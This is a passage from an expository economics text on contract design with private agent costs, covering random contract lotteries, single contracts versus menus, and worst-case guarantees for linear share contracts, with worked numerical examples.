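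Some problems with two private numbers are easy because only one combination of them affects incentives. In *Matching Tasks to Agents*, a principal assigns a task to one of several contractors, who privately know what the work would cost them and how likely they are to succeed. A contractor with a cost of $2 and a 50% chance of success will do the work if success pays at least $4, and so will one with a cost of $4 who is certain to succeed. Only the ratio of cost to success probability affects their incentives, and a rule is implementable exactly when a contractor's chance of getting the task never rises with this ratio. A version of Myerson's method then finds the best mechanism in polynomial time for any number of contractors. With several tasks, the order of types by ratio can differ from one task to another, and the method no longer works.

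### Drawing the contract by lot

The principal can sometimes earn more by choosing the contract at random after the agent reports a type. Alon and colleagues give an example with the usual four effort levels, but with outcomes worth $20 and $35 instead of $10 and $30. The agent's cost is equally likely to be $1 or $3. One, three and ten units of effort bring in $20, $27.50 and $35 on average.

Under the best ordinary menu, the principal pays the $3 type $3 for one unit. The $1 type could take that contract and net $2, so the principal pays that type $5 on average for three units, $2 more than the effort costs. The principal earns $19.75 on average.

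Suppose that an agent who reports a cost of $1 gets one of two contracts, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $14 for the $35 outcome and recommends ten units, and the other pays $1 and $5 for the two outcomes and recommends three units. The agent nets $4 under the first and nothing under the second, and the average of $2 is enough for the agent to report truthfully. The principal keeps $21 or $24.50, an average of $22.75, compared with $22.50 from this type under the ordinary menu. Overall, the principal earns $19.875.

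The principal must leave the $1 type $2 so that it reports truthfully. Under the ordinary menu, the principal gets no extra work for this money. The lottery earns more because it uses the same $2 to get more effort. Asking this type for ten units requires leaving it $4, so asking half the time leaves it $2 on average. Ten units create 50 cents more value than three, and the principal gains this amount on a quarter of all agents.

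The lottery has to be over pairs of a contract and a recommended action. If the principal drew the two independently, it could do just as well by offering the average payments and recommending whichever of the actions earned it the most.

Lotteries also help in the original four-action example. Under the $14 contract, the $1 type nets $4, which is $1 more than it needs to report its cost truthfully. The brand can use that slack to get more work from the $4 type by giving an agent who reports a cost of $4 the contract that pays $4 and $20 one time in seven. Under that contract, the agent does three units instead of one. The $1 type would net 6/7 × 3 + 1/7 × 10 = $4 by claiming a cost of $4, so it still has no reason to lie. The brand's average earnings rise from $11 to about $11.14, and no other lottery does better.

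Lotteries make the best menu easier to compute as well as more profitable. Averaging the payments in ordinary contracts can change what the agent does. If the principal in the first example replaced the coin toss with a contract that paid the average amounts, $0.50 and $9.50, the $1 type would always do three units, and the gain would disappear. Without lotteries, each combination of actions therefore needs its own linear programme. If the principal instead tosses a coin between two incentive-compatible menus after the agent reports, the result is also incentive-compatible, and everyone's expected earnings are the average of their earnings from the two. The principal can therefore choose all the probabilities in one large linear programme.

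This programme has one unknown for every possible contract, but only one honesty constraint for each pair of types. Castiglioni and colleagues solve it through its dual, repeatedly finding the contract most worth adding. Once the honest type's action is fixed, finding that contract means solving a small linear programme. Their algorithm comes within any chosen amount of the best profit in polynomial time, even when the agent has several private numbers.

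The algorithm only comes close to the optimum because a best lottery may not exist, which an earlier version of the paper got wrong. Suppose the principal has to leave some type $3 on average, and can do so without tempting other types only by giving that type a job that costs $4 of effort and is worth nothing to the principal.

| Chance of getting the job | Payment for the job | Average payment |
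|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7 | $7 |
| 1 in 10 | $34 | $3.40 |
| 1 in 100 | $304 | $3.04 |

As the job becomes rarer, the principal has to pay for less effort, so the average payment approaches $3. It never reaches $3 because a job that nobody ever gets pays nothing. *Matching Tasks to Agents* has a similar example with two agents and two tasks.

### Offering everyone the same contract

Lotteries over contracts are rare in practice, and so are menus. Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues cite an observation that most construction contracts are variants of fixed-price and cost-plus contracts, and that the industry does not use menus. The next table shows how much the brand gives up in the four-action example as its offer gets simpler.

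| What the brand offers | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Upper limit (effort visible) | $11.50 |
| Best lottery over contracts | $11.14 |
| Best menu | $11.00 |
| Best single contract, paying $4 and $8 | $10.00 |
| Best fixed share of the reward, 40% | $9.00 |

A 40% share is the smallest that gets any work from the $4 type, who does one unit. The $1 type does three.

The loss from offering a single contract is small here, but it can be large when there are many actions. Castiglioni and colleagues construct problems with n actions in which the best menu earns at least n/24 times as much as the best single contract. In these problems, one outcome brings in all the profit, and each type also has a "marker" outcome that is worth nothing to the principal. Each type's useful action produces that type's marker as often as it produces the profitable outcome, so a menu can pay each type only for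 its own marker.

A single contract would have to pay for many markers at once. But each useful action has a decoy action that costs the agent slightly more, is no better at producing the profit, and produces all the markers. Under that contract, agents would choose the decoys and collect payment for every marker.

With several private numbers, the gap can also grow with the number of types, as *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (2023) shows.

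Castiglioni and colleagues prove that a single contract is as good as any menu or lottery when the cost per unit is the only private number, the principal can fine the agent, and the actions' outcome probabilities are linearly independent. Linear independence means that no action's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others', even with negative weights. The principal can then choose the average payment for each action separately, as if it could see the action, and one price list for actions is enough for every type. The four-action example meets neither condition, since payments can't be negative and the outcome probabilities for three units are the average of those for one unit and ten. According to *How to sell a service with uncertain outcomes* (2025), a single contract also earns the most for a seller who performs a service for a buyer, if the buyer can rely on the seller's action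 and the buyer's type is a single number.

Gottlieb and Moreira, who assume limited liability, also identify cases in which the best menu is a single *debt contract*, under which the principal takes the reward up to a fixed amount and the agent keeps the rest. As Alon and colleagues explain, this result differs from the one for uniform costs, where a half share of the reward is best, because Gottlieb and Moreira assume the agent produces something even without effort.

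Suppose an agent brings in $10 without trying and $30 by doing work that costs the agent $6. A fixed share of revenue must be at least 30% to make the extra $20 worth the effort, so the principal pays $9. If the principal instead takes the first $24 as a debt, the agent keeps $6 after working and nothing after idling, so the principal pays only $6. If idling brought in nothing, a 20% share would be enough, and the principal would again pay $6.

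### How much a fixed share can lose

A linear contract needs only one number, the agent's share of the reward, and its worst-case loss is known. The simplest guarantee, from the 2023 paper by Alon and colleagues, is that the best linear contract earns at least half as much as the best menu of contracts when costs start at zero and their density never rises.

If the density of costs never increases, the probability of a cost below c is at least c times the density at c, so G(c)/g(c) ≥ c and the virtual cost is at least 2c. By the same comparison as for uniform costs, an agent who gets half the reward therefore works at least as hard as under the best rule for visible effort. The reward is then at least as large as under that rule, where the principal can't earn more than the full reward. By keeping half, the principal earns at least half of what that rule would give.

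If we make no assumption about the distribution, the best share earns at least 1/n of the best menu's profit, where n is the number of actions other than idling. To see why, take the best rule for visible effort and split its profit into steps. Suppose a step adds Δγ units of effort for every type with a cost up to z, and adds ΔR to the expected reward. By the payment identity, the principal pays z for each of these units, so the step earns

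G(z)·(ΔR − z·Δγ).

Suppose the principal offers everyone the share α = z·Δγ/ΔR. The type with cost z is just willing to take this step, and is also willing to take the earlier ones because they bring in more reward per unit of effort. Every type with a cost up to z therefore brings in at least ΔR, so the principal keeps at least G(z)·(1 − α)·ΔR, which is the whole profit from the step. There are at most n steps, so the best one earns at least 1/n of the total, and the share designed for it earns at least as much.

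These guarantees are often far below what the contracts earn. In the earlier counterexample to the relax-and-check method, the steps for one, three and 5.5 units earn $90.01, $86.00 and $84.78, so the 1/n argument guarantees $90.01 and the half-share argument guarantees $130.40. But the best share, 7.5%, earns $260.41, only 4 cents less than the best menu without lotteries.

Paying the agent a share of the reward does badly when each extra unit of reward costs the agent almost as much as it brings in. Alon and colleagues adapt an example of this from work on agents with known costs. In the example, the agent's cost is known, and each action leads to a different reward with certainty.

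| Reward | Cost to the agent | Total value | Smallest share that induces it | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $8.10 | $1.90 | 81% | $1.90 |
| $100 | $97.20 | $2.80 | 99% | $1 |
| $1,000 | $996.30 | $3.70 | 99.9% | $1 |

Moving from the second action to the third brings in another $900 but costs the agent another $899.10, so the agent needs at least a 99.9% share to choose the third. The principal could instead pay $996.30 for the $1,000 reward and nothing for the others, and keep $3.70. If the table continued to 20 actions, the best contract would earn $19 and the best share would still earn $1.90. The largest reward would then be 10²⁰ dollars, which shows how extreme the worst cases are.

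Private costs remove this problem only if they vary enough among the agents who are worth hiring. If costs are uniform between $1 and $100 but returns are as thin as these, only agents with costs very close to $1 create any value. The principal then in effect knows the cost, and shares do just as badly. The 2023 guarantees for costs that start above zero therefore include a condition on the whole problem. If the density of costs never rises, and agents whose cost is more than three times the lowest account for at least two thirds of the total virtual welfare (reward minus virtual cost times effort), then the best share earns at least 27% of the best menu's profit.

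When agents have several private numbers, the loss from using a share can grow without limit as the number of types increases, even if agents have only a few actions.

### Large menus and stronger agents

The best menu can be awkward to use even if it is easy to compute. Alon and colleagues give problems with n actions and a small, fixed number of outcomes in which the best menu needs at least (n − 1)/2 different contracts. With 101 actions, the agent has at least 50 contracts to compare. Larger menus are also harder to learn from data. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025) finds that a standard measure of how much data the principal needs grows in proportion to the size of the menu.

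The principal can also earn less from the best menu when the agents are better. Alon and colleagues show this with an example with three actions besides idling. In the version below, the top result is worth $10,000 to the principal and the others are worth nothing. The first column shows what each action costs an ordinary agent.

| Cost to an ordinary agent | Chance of plain result | Chance of middle result | Chance of top result | Expected reward |
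|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 99.75% | 0% | 0.25% | $25 |
| $50 | 49% | 50% | 1% | $100 |
| $10,000 | 0% | 98.99% | 1.01% | $101 |

If every agent is ordinary, the principal does best by paying $100 for the middle result, which an agent can't produce for free. Agents then choose the $50 action, collect $50 on average, and leave the principal $50.

Now suppose that one agent in ten is tireless, so that none of these actions costs them anything. Tireless agents can take the contract meant for ordinary agents, choose the third action and collect the $100 almost every time. The principal then keeps about $2 from each of them, even though they could bring in slightly more than ordinary agents.

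The principal could avoid this by paying for the top result instead. But the top result is weaker evidence of the $50 action, so the principal would have to pay ordinary agents $66.67 on average instead of $50. With only one tireless agent in ten, the principal does better to keep paying for the middle result, and average profit falls from $50 to about $45.

In an auction in which each bidder's type is a single number, replacing some bidders with others who have higher values never lowers the seller's maximum revenue.
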